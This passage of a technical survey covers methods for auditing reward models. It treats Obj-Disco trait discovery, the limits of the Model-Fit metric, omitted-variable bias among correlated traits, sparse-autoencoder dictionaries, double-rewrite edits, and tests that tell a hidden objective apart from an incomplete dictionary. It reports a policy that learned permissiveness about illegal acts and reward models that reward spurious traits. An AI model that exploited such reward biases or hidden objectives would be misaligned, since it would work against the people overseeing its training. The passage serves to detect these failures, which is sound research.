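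Each round starts with 100 random prompts. Obj-Disco averages each prompt's squared residual over the checkpoints and keeps the 25 prompts with the highest averages. It then shows GPT-4o-mini how the policy's answers to these prompts changed during training, in batches of three prompts, along with the traits already on the list. For each batch, GPT-4o-mini proposes two new traits of five to ten words each, giving up to 18 candidates.

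Obj-Disco selects candidates greedily. It tries adding each one to the existing list, fits the weights on all checkpoints but the last, and predicts the rewards at the last checkpoint. It keeps the candidate with the lowest prediction error and does not revise earlier choices.

The winning candidate must then pass two tests. The interpretability test requires its ratings to be within 0.15, on average, of those a person would give from the description alone. Obj-Disco estimates the person's ratings by averaging those of two language models. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, also produced the ratings being tested. If it repeats those ratings, the measured gap is half the difference between the two models, so a trait could pass even if the models disagree by 0.3 on average.

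A trait passes the other test if the policy's average rating on it follows a predictable trend during training, such as a straight line or a curve that levels off, with a squared prediction error of at most 0.12. This allows a typical error of up to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the test can reject only traits whose ratings are very erratic.

If a candidate fails, Obj-Disco discards it and begins another round. It stops when the list contains $k$ traits, a number the user chooses, however large the remaining residual is. Chen and colleagues suggest adding traits until the error stops falling by much or a new trait repeats an old one. When they asked for five traits from a reward made of three, the first three closely matched the real ones and the other two were narrower, related traits.

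Obj-Disco also uses raw scores, so some rounds may focus on prompts whose residuals are large only because of a per-prompt offset. Subtracting each prompt's average from its scores and ratings before fitting would avoid this.

### What a Model-Fit of 90 per cent measures

The headline result is that Obj-Disco "consistently captures > 90% of reward behavior". This figure is not a share of explained variance. To compute it, Chen and colleagues trained a new policy on the reward predicted from the discovered traits, scored its answers with the real reward, and compared the average with that of a policy trained on the real reward directly:

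$$\text{Model-Fit} = \frac{\text{average } R^* \text{ of the policy trained on the traits}}{\text{average } R^* \text{ of the policy trained on } R^*}$$

Obj-Disco was the only method that consistently exceeded 90 per cent, both for artificial rewards made of three known traits and for open reward models, including one from the Skywork family.

Model-Fit divides the average score of a policy trained on the traits by that of a policy trained on the real reward. If those averages are 9 and 10, Model-Fit is 90 per cent. But if the policy averaged 8 before any training, training on the traits produced only half the improvement that training on the real reward did. The ratio also depends on the score's arbitrary zero point. Adding 10 to every score in this example raises Model-Fit to 95 per cent. If the averages were −2 for the policy trained on the traits and −1 for the other, Model-Fit would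 be 200 per cent, even though the policy trained on the traits scored worse.

Even with a sensible zero point, a ratio of averages would not show how much of the variation between answers the traits explain. A list of traits could leave half the variance unexplained and still produce an excellent policy, if training could not exploit the unexplained half. Obj-Error is the better measure here, because its square divided by the variance of the reward is the unexplained share. Obj-Disco minimises Obj-Error during the search, but the main results are all reported as Model-Fit.

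In a user study, sixteen people made 480 choices about which of four answers most resembled one from the original trained policy. They chose the Obj-Disco policy's answer 35.6 per cent of the time, compared with 27.1 per cent for a policy trained on traits from a single request to a language model (the zero-shot method) and 20.6 per cent for the untrained model. Iterative filtering, which proposes many traits and discards those that fail the two tests, got 16.7 per cent. Obj-Disco's lead is statistically significant, but its margin over the untrained model is smaller than one would expect if its traits reproduced nine tenths of what the reward had taught.

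### A misaligned objective in 20 of 34 runs

The most useful evidence comes from a policy that Chen and colleagues trained on an open reward model for helpfulness, using prompts from a harmlessness dataset. Such a model can end up rewarding help with harmful requests. In one run, Obj-Disco assigned weights of 0.35 to specific practical advice, 0.27 to length and 0.08 to "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". The researchers read answers from the final policy to check that it showed such behaviour.

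They repeated the search 34 times with each method, and a language model decided whether any trait on the resulting list was misaligned.

| Method | Runs that found a misaligned objective | $p$-value against Obj-Disco |
|---|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 58.8% | |
| Greedy choice from 15 prepared traits | 44.1% | 0.33 |
| Obj-Disco with random prompts | 32.4% | 0.051 |
| Greedy choice from 3 prepared traits | 23.5% | 0.006 |
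| Iterative filtering | 20.6% | 0.003 |
| Zero-shot with less text | 5.9% | < 0.001 |
| Zero-shot | 0% | < 0.001 |

Only the comparison with random prompts isolates the benefit of searching the residual. Searching the residual succeeded in 20 runs and using random prompts in 11, a large difference, though its p-value is slightly above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The much wider gap to iterative filtering is not evidence of this benefit, because that method also uses high-residual prompts after its first round. It differs mainly in choosing among the proposed traits at random.

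The result also depends on what counts as misaligned. The judge was told to flag only clear cases and to treat greater detail as harmless. One run with random prompts produced the trait "increase factual specificity about poisons", with a weight of 0.23, and the study did not count it as a success. A less cautious judge might have narrowed the gap.

Separate runs can contradict one another. One list rewarded permissiveness about illegal acts, while another gave a weight of 0.03 to reducing endorsement of illegal or harmful activities. Such small weights, fitted on 100 prompts, are weak evidence by themselves. About four runs in ten found nothing misaligned, so a single clean run gives an auditor little reassurance.

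Repeated runs are more informative. In a follow-up, Chen and colleagues took a discovered trait that rewarded detail about illegal activities, replaced it with one that discouraged harmful advice, and trained the policy again. In ten new runs, they found no misaligned trait. If the behaviour had persisted and each run still had a 59 per cent chance of revealing it, all ten would miss it about once in 7,000 attempts.

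### Traits that no sampled answer has

A regression can find only traits that vary among the answers it covers. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, get round this by rewriting answers. They look for traits that raise the reward model's score but make the answer worse in the judgement of a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each trait $A$, other language models make minimal edits to produce pairs of answers that differ only in that trait. The strength of the reward model's preference is

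$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y_{A=1}) - R(x, y_{A=0})\big]$$

and $J(A)$ is the share of pairs in which Claude prefers the version with the trait. The trait is a bias if $R(A)$ is above zero and $J(A)$ is below one half.

A language model first reads several answers to a prompt, along with their scores, and suggests traits. Over five rounds, the search keeps the traits that best combine a high $R(A)$ with a low $J(A)$ and generates variations on them. Wang and colleagues ran it on 20 topics for Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. They ended with 17 candidate traits from seven topics, and ten of these traits were significant for both the reward model and the judge on new prompts.

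On questions about politicians, the reward model often preferred answers with three spaces between words. The search reached this trait from a typo in one sampled answer. It first tried spelling errors, which lowered the score by 0.40 points, then repeated words, which lowered it by 0.76, and then extra spaces, which raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces raised the score by 0.41, but Claude preferred the triple-spaced version in only 3 per cent of pairs.

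None of the original answers contained triple spaces, so the preference added nothing to their residuals, and searching the worst-predicted answers could not have found it. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy might never discover it either, because triple spacing is so far from how language models normally write.

Rewriting responses doesn't guarantee that a trait is described correctly. For questions about invented events, the search found that the reward model favoured a short quotation attributed to a named official. The researchers suspected a broader preference and tested subtly false details of any kind. These raised the score by 2.52 points on average, although Claude preferred them in only 15.6 per cent of pairs. A regression that included only the quotations would have left the reward for other invented details in the residual.

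Wang and colleagues also planted known preferences in a reward model and added random noise to its scores. The first step of the search often proposed the right trait even when the noise was much larger than the planted effect. It did worst when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled answers had the trait. The success rates are imprecise because each setting had only ten attempts, but they suggest that how much the answers vary in the trait can matter more than the size of its effect.

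### Explanations that predict the winner but not the score

A trait may predict which answer a reward model prefers without causing the preference. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to read two answers and name three traits that explain why one scored higher. They tested each trait by adding it to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and by removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. They first trained the models to imitate GPT-4o, then trained them on examples of traits that had passed and failed these tests.

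To measure prediction, the researchers gave another language model a trait and the two answers, and asked which answer fitted the trait better. Across three reward models, it picked the reward model's preferred answer in 82 to 92 per cent of cases. But only 38 to 48 per cent of the traits passed in both directions, compared with 35 to 38 per cent for GPT-4o without the extra training. The test checks only the direction of each change, so some traits may have passed by chance.

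The changes in score do not add up to the gap either. In one example, a user asks whether a MacBook has three legs or four. The better answer, which explains that a laptop has no legs, scores 3.61, and the worse one, which says it has four, scores −3.13, a gap of 6.73.

| Trait | Added to the worse answer | Removed from the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explains what the object is | +1.46 | −2.29 |
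| Clarifies the context | +5.56 | −0.33 |
| Describes the physical structure | +5.73 | −0.69 |
| Sum | +12.76 | −3.31 |

All three traits passed, but together they account for 189 per cent of the gap when added and 49 per cent when removed. This is probably because the traits are redundant, like the two features that both detect apologies. Any one of the added sentences may be enough to correct the mistake about the legs.

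He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for biases. From 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six suspected shortcuts: padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, broadening the scope, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. They inserted these traits into rejected answers and trained the reward model to keep rejecting those answers. Its accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain did not depend on the discovered traits. The traits mattered more on a separate test of bias, where accuracy rose from 69.0 to 74.5 per cent with them and to only 70.1 with ordinary data.

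### Biases missing from earlier lists

Some influences on the score are hard to find by asking what is good or bad about an answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models and found two such influences that earlier work on reward models had largely overlooked. One was a preference for answer options in certain positions. Moving the correct option around a list changed the results by 2 to 28 per cent, depending on the model and the position.

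The other was a preference for the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how probable each of ten language models found an answer, per byte of text, and compared it with the others:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

where $s_m$ is the average log-probability per byte under language model $m$. A positive value means that the answer is more typical of $m$ than of the other models. Over 4,800 answers, the rank correlation between this quantity and the reward had an average size of about 0.1, which corresponds to 1 per cent of the variance in reward ranks. Every reward model also had stronger correlations with some individual language models, at 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or 4 to 16 per cent of the variance.

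A judge would struggle to rate how much an answer sounds like one version of Qwen rather than another, and a proposer limited to ten plain words would be unlikely to suggest that trait. The reward model's preference for it would look like noise in a regression on named traits, even though it is systematic. The size of this preference is uncertain because the correlations pool many prompts, and some of the effect may come from topics that both raise the reward and suit a particular language model.

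Fein and colleagues also show that naming a trait may not be enough. For some biases, they found the direction in the reward model's final activation that separated answers with and without the trait, and removed that direction. This worked well for length, reducing the rank correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 in an older reward model. It did not work for agreement with the user, because removing the reward for agreeing with wrong suggestions also removed some of the reward for agreeing with right ones. A regression that gives agreement a single weight would probably have the same problem.

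### Noise and vagueness in the ratings

Even a complete list leaves a residual if the ratings are inaccurate. *RoPoLL* (2026), a paper on panels of language-model judges, assumes that every answer has a reference score on each attribute, which an evaluation can only estimate. Suppose a reward model's score depends on a single trait, so that $r = \beta t$, and the judge reports $t + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent noise. A regression on the judge's ratings explains only the share

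$$\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(t)}{\operatorname{Var}(t) + \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

of the variance in reward. It also underestimates the weight as $\lambda\beta$. If the noise varies as much as the trait does, half the variance remains unexplained although the only relevant trait is on the list.

This is a realistic amount of noise. In a study with 15 participants and 400 ratings, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.497 between people's ratings of answers and a language model's. If the people made no errors, $\lambda$ would be the square of this correlation, about 0.25, and the model's ratings would leave three quarters of the variance unexplained. If the people and the model were equally noisy, with independent errors, $\lambda$ would be about 0.5. The tests of Obj-Disco with artificial rewards largely avoided this problem because a language model supplied both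 the true reward and the trait ratings, which probably shared many errors.

Noise can also misdirect a search of the residual. If the judge rates answers to certain prompts unreliably, those prompts will have large residuals, and the proposer will look there for a new trait. Repeated ratings can reveal this problem. If $\lambda = 0.5$, averaging four independent ratings raises $\lambda$ to 0.8 and cuts the unexplained share from 50 to 20 per cent, whereas a residual due to a missing trait would not shrink. But a judge that consistently mistakes confidence for correctness will make the same error in all four ratings, so the analyst also needs ratings from different models or from people.

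Vague descriptions cause a similar loss. One of the traits Obj-Disco found was "enhance specificity and clarity in practical advice responses". Suppose the reward depends only on specificity, while the judge's rating averages specificity and clarity. If the two are independent and have equal variance, the rating explains half of the variance in reward, even without noise. Obj-Disco also has a language model write a new scoring guide and example answers for each trait that lacks them, so the same description can mean slightly different things in separate runs.

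People also find such descriptions hard to apply. Chen and colleagues showed 20 participants four examples of how a policy's answers had changed during training and asked which of four traits described the change. Participants were right 39.9 per cent of the time when Obj-Disco had selected the examples to illustrate the trait, and 25.5 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, when the examples were random. An analyst with a large residual might therefore try splitting or rewording the existing traits before looking for new ones.

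## How the choice of channels changes the residual

When a listed trait tends to occur with an unlisted one, a regression attributes some of the unlisted trait's effect to the listed one. This omitted-variable bias can make a short list of channels look almost complete, and it makes the size of the residual depend on the texts in the audit as well as on the reward model.

### A small residual and a large preference

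Suppose a reward model's score is $r = L + H$, where $L$ is the answer's length and $H$ is a feature the analyst has not listed, such as how confident the tone is. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so an increase of one standard deviation in either adds one point to the score. Longer answers tend to be more confident, and the correlation between $L$ and $H$ is 0.8.

The analyst regresses the score on length alone. To see what happens, split $H$ into the part that length predicts and a remainder $e$ that is unrelated to length:

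$$H = 0.8L + e, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(e) = 1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

$$r = L + H = 1.8L + e$$

The regression gives length a weight of 1.8 instead of 1. The score has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6 and the residual 0.36, so length appears to explain 90 per cent of the variance, even though $H$ and length affect the score equally.

More generally, if $r = \beta_L L + \beta_H H$ and the correlation is $\rho$, then

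$$\hat\beta_L = \beta_L + \beta_H\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(L,H)}{\operatorname{Var}(L)}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\text{residual}) = \beta_H^2\,\operatorname{Var}(H)\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where $\hat\beta_L$ is the fitted weight. For the reward model in the example, different sets of answers would give these results:

| Correlation of $L$ and $H$ | Fitted weight on length | Variance of score | Variance of residual | Explained |
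|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 10% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 1.95 | 3.9 | 0.10 | 97.5% |

The reward model is the same in every row. The residual is also the same size in units of reward at correlations of −0.8 and 0.8, but it accounts for 90 per cent of the variance at −0.8 and 10 per cent at 0.8.

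The residual does not put an upper limit on the strength of a hidden preference. If a preference for one unlisted feature causes a residual with standard deviation $s$, increasing that feature by one standard deviation changes the score by $s/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the feature's correlation with the listed features. The analyst doesn't know $\rho$, and the change is $1.7s$ if $\rho$ is 0.8 but $7.1s$ if it is 0.99.

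When the correlation is high, few answers reveal the effect of $H$. A long answer in an average tone, with $L = 2$ and $H = 0$, scores 2, while the regression predicts 3.6. If both traits are normally distributed, fewer than one in 200 answers of that length have an average or less confident tone. Such correlations are probably common, since *Reward Bias Substitution* assumes that deployed reward models rely on several correlated features, which is why correcting one bias can strengthen another.

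In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the bias with a classifier that scores the sentiment of film reviews and should be barely affected by their length. They built eleven sets of reviews. In the first, half of both the positive and the negative reviews were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. The difference in average score between long and short reviews grew from set to set, although the classifier never changed. They found the same pattern with ArmoRM, whose apparent preference for helpfulness grew as they made helpful answers more likely to be complex.

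Apparent preferences also vary between ordinary datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring which traits human feedback encourages, reports strengths of 0.34, 0.26 and 0.16 for the preference for verbose answers in three datasets, and 0.14, 0.15 and 0.01 for politeness in the same three. The people in the third dataset may care less about politeness, or polite answers there may have fewer other qualities that people like, and the strengths alone are not enough to tell which.

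### Credit for overlapping channels

Adding $H$ to the list would remove the residual in the example, but it would not settle how much each channel explains. If length enters the regression first, it explains 90 per cent of the variance and $H$ adds 10 per cent. If $H$ enters first, it explains 90 per cent and length adds 10 per cent. The order matters because the two features share most of their variation, even though they do not interact.

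*When Do Covariates Matter?* (Gelbach, 2016) describes the same problem in economics, where researchers often add variables one at a time and watch how the estimate of interest changes. Suppose the score is $L + A + B$, where $L$ is length, and each pair of channels has a correlation of 0.5. The weight on length is 2 when it is the only channel and 1 when all three are present. Adding $A$ first lowers the weight to 1.33, and adding $B$ then lowers it to 1, so $A$ seems to account for two thirds of the fall. If $B$ is added first, $B$ seems to account for two thirds instead.

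Gelbach's solution uses the omitted-variable formula. It multiplies each added channel's weight in the full regression by the slope from regressing that channel on length. This gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for both $A$ and $B$, whatever order they are added in. However, the method needs measurements of every channel, so it cannot attribute bias to a channel that nobody listed.

Groups of neurons inside a reward model can overlap in the same way. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on comparisons about helpfulness, harmlessness or both. For each objective, they listed the 10 per cent of neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant data. About 50 per cent of the neurons on at least one of the helpfulness and harmlessness lists were on both, compared with 30 per cent for random lists with the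 same number of neurons in each layer.

They then set groups of neurons to zero in the models trained on both objectives and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Neurons removed | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| On the harmlessness list only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| On the helpfulness list only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

If these losses add up, an analyst who credits the helpfulness list first would assign it 10.0 of the 11.2 points lost on harmlessness tasks, while one who credits the harmlessness list first would assign the helpfulness list none. With an overlap of 50 per cent, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, but this difference in size explains only part of the difference in effect.

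High average activation is also a loose criterion, because a neuron that responds to almost any text would appear on both lists. Tanwar and Atanasova therefore copied the shared neurons' activations from the helpfulness and harmlessness models into the mixed ones. On harmlessness tasks, the two sets of activations tended to change accuracy in opposite directions, with an average agreement of −0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.375 for random neurons. The difference was small on helpfulness tasks, at −0.04 for shared neurons and 0.09 for random ones. The shared neurons seem to carry different information in the two models, so a single label for them would be misleading.

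### How finely to divide a trait

A broad channel can hide preferences that cancel out. Suppose a reward model adds a point for bold text and subtracts a point for lists, and that bold text and lists are unrelated and equally variable. A "formatting" channel that sums them explains none of the variance in reward, while separate channels for bold text and lists explain all of it.

Pooling datasets can have the same effect as pooling traits. Movva and colleagues had a language model judge 10,000 pairs of answers from each of several preference datasets on the same list of traits. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win in the Reddit and LMArena datasets, but less likely in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

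Dividing traits too finely causes a different problem. If two channels are nearly the same, such as "confident" and "assertive", a regression can give them weights of 1 and 0, or 3 and −2, with almost the same predictions. The residual barely changes, but the weights may have little meaning. At a correlation of 0.95, the uncertainty of each weight is 3.2 times what it would be if the channels were unrelated.

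Movva and colleagues tested dictionaries of 16, 32, 64 and 128 features on seven preference datasets. The larger dictionaries did not predict people's choices any better. The share of features that were both distinct and well described fell from 39.3 per cent at 32 features to 29.2 per cent at 128. The number of such features still rose, in one dataset from 24 to 72. Two analysts could therefore have the same residual with feature lists of very different lengths.

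### Channels that are consequences of the preference

Some channels are effects of the preference that the analyst is looking for. Suppose a reward model rewards confidence, so the policy learns to sound confident and, as a result, often opens its answers with "Certainly!". The reward model does not reward the opening itself, but an analyst may notice it and add it to the list of channels.

Suppose the new channel, the opening, equals $H$ plus independent noise with variance 0.25. If the correlation between length and confidence is still 0.8, the regression gives the opening a weight of 0.59 and length a weight of 1.33. The unexplained share falls from 10 to 4 per cent, even though the opening has no effect on the score and the list still omits confidence, which does affect it. In this example, deleting the opening while leaving the tone unchanged would expose the mistake.

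The extreme case is a channel for "overall quality". If a judge's quality ratings match $L + H$, this channel gets a weight of 1, length gets a weight of 0, and the residual disappears. But the analyst has learned no more than they would from an SAE feature that tracks the score. Features in a reward model's late layers carry the same risk, because they may already combine the preferences the analyst wants to separate.

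A boxed final answer in a mathematical solution may be a consequence of this kind, since a model that solves the problem usually then boxes the result. The SAE features of Nagilla and colleagues mostly tracked signs of a finished solution, including boxes. Their classifier based only on length and two such signs ranked a high-reward attempt above a low-reward one about 70 per cent of the time. Length alone achieved 60 per cent, and a classifier that used the attempt's words achieved 75 per cent on held-out data.

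### Channels chosen after seeing the residual

Searching the residual for new channels will produce some accidental matches. Suppose a residual is pure noise across 100 answers, and an analyst tests 18 unrelated channels, the most that Obj-Disco proposes in a round. The best one will typically appear to explain about 4 per cent of the residual's variance. With 16,384 channels, a common size for an SAE dictionary, the best will appear to explain about 16 per cent, though it would explain nothing on new answers.

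Nagilla and colleagues found that their SAE's full set of 16,384 features did not separate high-reward from low-reward attempts, with a silhouette score of 0.005. They then kept only the features that individually separated the groups, and used a standard method to map the attempts into clusters. The score rose to 0.79, but they had selected the features and measured the separation on the same attempts.

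Selecting the most discriminating features was not enough on its own to produce the clusters. When Nagilla and colleagues mapped the attempts in the same way using the 50 most discriminating features of an SAE trained on ordinary text, the score was only 0.02. The SAE trained on the reward-selected attempts had therefore learned something about them. Nagilla and colleagues did not train an SAE on similar attempts that were not selected by reward, so it is unclear whether the difference came from the reward selection or just from training on the same subject matter.

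### Editing one trait at a time

Edits can break the correlations that cause omitted-variable bias. In the example of length and confidence, lengthening an answer by one standard deviation without changing its tone raises the score by 1, however strongly the two traits are correlated in the audit. But it is difficult to change only the length.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five traits: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each trait, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, then rewrote each answer once to exaggerate the trait and again to reduce it. Four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data compared the two rewrites, and three people judged each pair.

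The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1 per cent of pairs, whereas people preferred it in 33.7 per cent. The models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5 per cent of pairs, and people in 20.9 per cent. The models preferred the more structured version in 89.5 per cent of pairs, but people's preference for structure was about as strong. Across all five traits, the models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4 per cent of pairs. These figures are percentages of pairs rather than points of reward, so an analyst could not subtract them from a score to calculate a residual.

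The result for jargon looks like omitted-variable bias in the human choices. In 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4 per cent of the time. In the edited pairs, people preferred the version with more jargon only 20.9 per cent of the time. Answers with jargon may usually be better in other ways, such as showing more expertise, and people may dislike the jargon itself. But the questions and judges also differed between the two sets of pairs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues note that a trait may be more noticeable when it is isolated.

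In one experiment, researchers edited training data to weaken its correlations. They inserted a trait into rejected answers that had lacked it, then trained reward models to prefer the original chosen answers. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, with drops of 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. The changes for length, structure and sycophancy were too small to distinguish from chance.

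### What edits change by accident

Language models rarely change only the trait they are asked to change. In one example, Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite a film review so that it no longer began with a vowel. The original was full of typing errors, and a reward model scored it at −7.6. GPT-4o also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

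Their solution is to rewrite the answer twice. If $y$ has the trait, $y'$ is the rewrite without it and $y''$ is a rewrite of $y'$ that restores it, the estimated effect is

$$r(y'') - r(y')$$

GPT-4o has now produced both versions, so neither contains typing errors. The second rewrite of the review also scored −5.6, giving an effect of zero. Across many reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more errors to reviews beginning with a vowel, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double-rewrite method for their pairs.

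The double rewrite also changed conclusions about real reward models. One model's developers had designed it to correct several biases in an earlier model, including a preference for length. The double rewrite suggested that this preference had fallen less than a simple comparison of averages implied, and that the new model might penalise complexity.

To prove that the method works, Reber and colleagues assume that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the trait. Correcting typos plausibly meets the first assumption. But a change that always comes with the trait does not cancel out. If lengthening an answer adds technical detail and shortening it removes that detail, the double rewrite measures the effects of length and detail together.

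The examples in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* change more than one feature at once. The longer version of a sentence about exercise adds aerobic exercise, 30 minutes a day and cortisol, so it is also more specific and technical. A vague answer about research on clarifying questions is a series of points with headings, while the precise version is in paragraphs. The reward models preferred the vague versions in about 61 per cent of pairs, and some of that preference may be for structure rather than vagueness. The appendix also prints the instruction for removing flattery in place of the one for removing structure. If the wrong instruction was actually used, the results for structure are difficult to interpret.

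Some traits cannot be isolated even in principle. *CoLD* (2025) corrects for length in reward models that score individual steps of mathematical reasoning. Isolating length perfectly would require a step with the same length and no content, which nobody can observe, so its estimate of the effect of length is only a proxy. Other traits, such as sentiment, do not apply to every text. When Reber and colleagues tried to reverse the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the final version was a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square".

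Almost any change of wording has some effect on a language model's output. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing each edit with paraphrases that change a similar amount of text but keep the meaning. When it applied this comparison to an earlier study in which language models had seemed sensitive to patients' demographics and to the style of medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant. The same method did find a clear gender bias in a task about people's occupations, so it can detect a real effect. For a reward model, the paraphrases would show how much of the shift in reward after an edit is due to rewording alone.

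### Remedies and their limits

Analysts can avoid many accidental matches by fixing the list of channels before they compute a residual, but the list then contains only what somebody has already thought of. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, corrects five biases chosen in advance, including length, exclamation marks and bold text. Its method may be less effective when the signals for a bias are spread widely through the model. It also selects neurons with a small validation set, so some risk of overfitting remains even with a fixed list.

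Testing on held-out data can expose accidental matches, but not omitted-variable bias if the new answers have the same correlations as the original ones. In the example of length and confidence, the formula $1.8L$ explains 90 per cent of the variance on any large sample from the original source, but only 18 per cent on answers where the two traits are unrelated. A useful held-out set therefore needs to come from a different source or contain deliberately unusual combinations, such as long, hesitant answers.

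Fein and colleagues fitted a correction for length on one dataset, where it worked, and then applied it to answers from another. In one reward model, this made the length bias worse, raising the rank correlation between length and score from 0.369 to 0.441.

An analyst can also try several reasonable lists and report the range of results. In the example, the weight on length would run from 1.0 to 1.8 and the unexplained share from 0 to 10 per cent, depending on whether the list included confidence. A narrow range doesn't show that the weight is right, because all the lists might omit the same preference. Oster (2013), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, describes the common practice among economists of treating an estimate as robust if it changes little when they add control variables. But if a list omitted confidence, adding a channel for punctuation that is unrelated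 to both length and confidence would leave the weight on length at 1.8, which is still wrong.

The analyst needs to compare the chosen channels with the same number of random ones, because random channels can also fit the score well. If a reward head's score is a linear function of a vector of 4,096 numbers, any 4,096 independent random directions reproduce the score exactly. A residual of zero would then be no evidence that the directions correspond to anything in the text.

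Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons in ordinary language models in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with either the feature directions or the patterns of activation fixed at random values, or with the directions kept close to a random starting point. These SAEs explained 79 per cent of the variance in activations and scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 85 per cent and 0.90 for normal SAEs. The directions kept close to their starting points could still move a fair amount, so that baseline was not wholly random.

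Another test of SAEs used artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input, recovered 43 per cent. An SAE could therefore explain most of the variance in a reward model's activations and still miss the features behind its rare preferences.

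Baselines are also useful for checking descriptions of features. Movva and colleagues compared their features with 5,000 explanations that people had written for their choices. In 60.4 per cent of cases, the explanation matched at least one of the four features active for that pair. Four random inactive features produced a match in 33.3 per cent of cases, so more than half of the matches could have occurred with the wrong features. The equivalent check for a search of the residual is to shuffle the residuals among the answers and run the whole search again. A new channel deserves attention only if it explains a larger share of the real residual than the best channel from the shuffled runs explains of the shuffled residuals.

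## Telling a hidden objective from an incomplete dictionary

A residual that also appears on new answers and exceeds anything in shuffled data is not an accident of the search, but it could still come from either a hidden objective or a harmless gap in the dictionary. The SAE lacks a feature in both cases, so showing that something is missing does not distinguish them. To tell them apart, the auditor has to find out how the missing content affects the score.

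### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a reward model adds 0.8 points to any recipe that contains chocolate, and the SAE has no feature for this. In pairs of recipes where only one contains chocolate, the residual will favour the chocolate recipe by 0.8 on average. If the SAE is just bad at reconstructing recipes, the residuals may be as large, but they will favour the chocolate recipe only about half the time. The direction of the residual is therefore more useful than its size for telling the two cases apart.

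Similar reasoning leads to five tests:

| Test | Harmless gap in the dictionary | Hidden objective in the residual | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a larger SAE, or one on relevant text | Residual shrinks and the new features are mundane | Residual shrinks if the text includes cases where the objective applies, and a new feature looks suspicious | On language models with planted triggers |
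| Repeat with new random seeds | Some large residuals move to other answers | The same answers keep large residuals in the same direction | On SAE features in language models, but not on reward residuals |
| Look for a pattern in the largest residuals | Large on unusual text, in both directions | Large in one direction on a class of answers that someone can describe | On reward models with named traits (Obj-Disco), but not with SAEs |
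| Patch the error from one answer into another | Little change in score, or changes in both directions | A consistent change in score | On verb agreement in a language model |
| Compare with a reward model believed clean | Similar residuals in both | A larger residual in the suspect | On language models only |

None of these tests is decisive. A dictionary trained on enough recipes would shrink the residual under either explanation, and the auditor would still have to read the new features to tell which was right. A harmless gap can also produce a one-sided residual. The penalty for web addresses in Riggs's preference model was one-sided and unintended, but it came from an imbalance in the training pairs.

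The auditor can repeat the analysis with new seeds by retraining either the SAE or the reward model. If retraining the SAE moves the large residuals to other answers, they came from the SAE. If they stay on the same answers, they could still be harmless, since SAEs of very different sizes tend to reconstruct the same tokens badly. If a preference disappears after the auditor retrains the reward model on the same preference data, it was an accident of one training run, but a policy trained on the original reward model could still exploit it.

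Patching the error at the last layer tells the auditor nothing new. With the normalisation held fixed, replacing answer $B$'s error with answer $A$'s changes $B$'s score by $w \cdot (e_A - e_B)$, which is the residual the auditor has already calculated. Patching at an earlier layer can reveal something new, because later blocks may amplify the error or be unaffected by it. That experiment would also need a control, such as realistic random vectors of the same length.

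Comparing the suspect model with a clean reference model helps to separate unusual preferences from ordinary ones. If the suspect model favours chocolate recipes by 0.8 points and another team's reward model favours them by 0.7, only 0.1 is peculiar to the suspect model. But the shared 0.7 may be just as unintended, because both models could have learned it from similar human choices.

### Triggers that the dictionary has never seen

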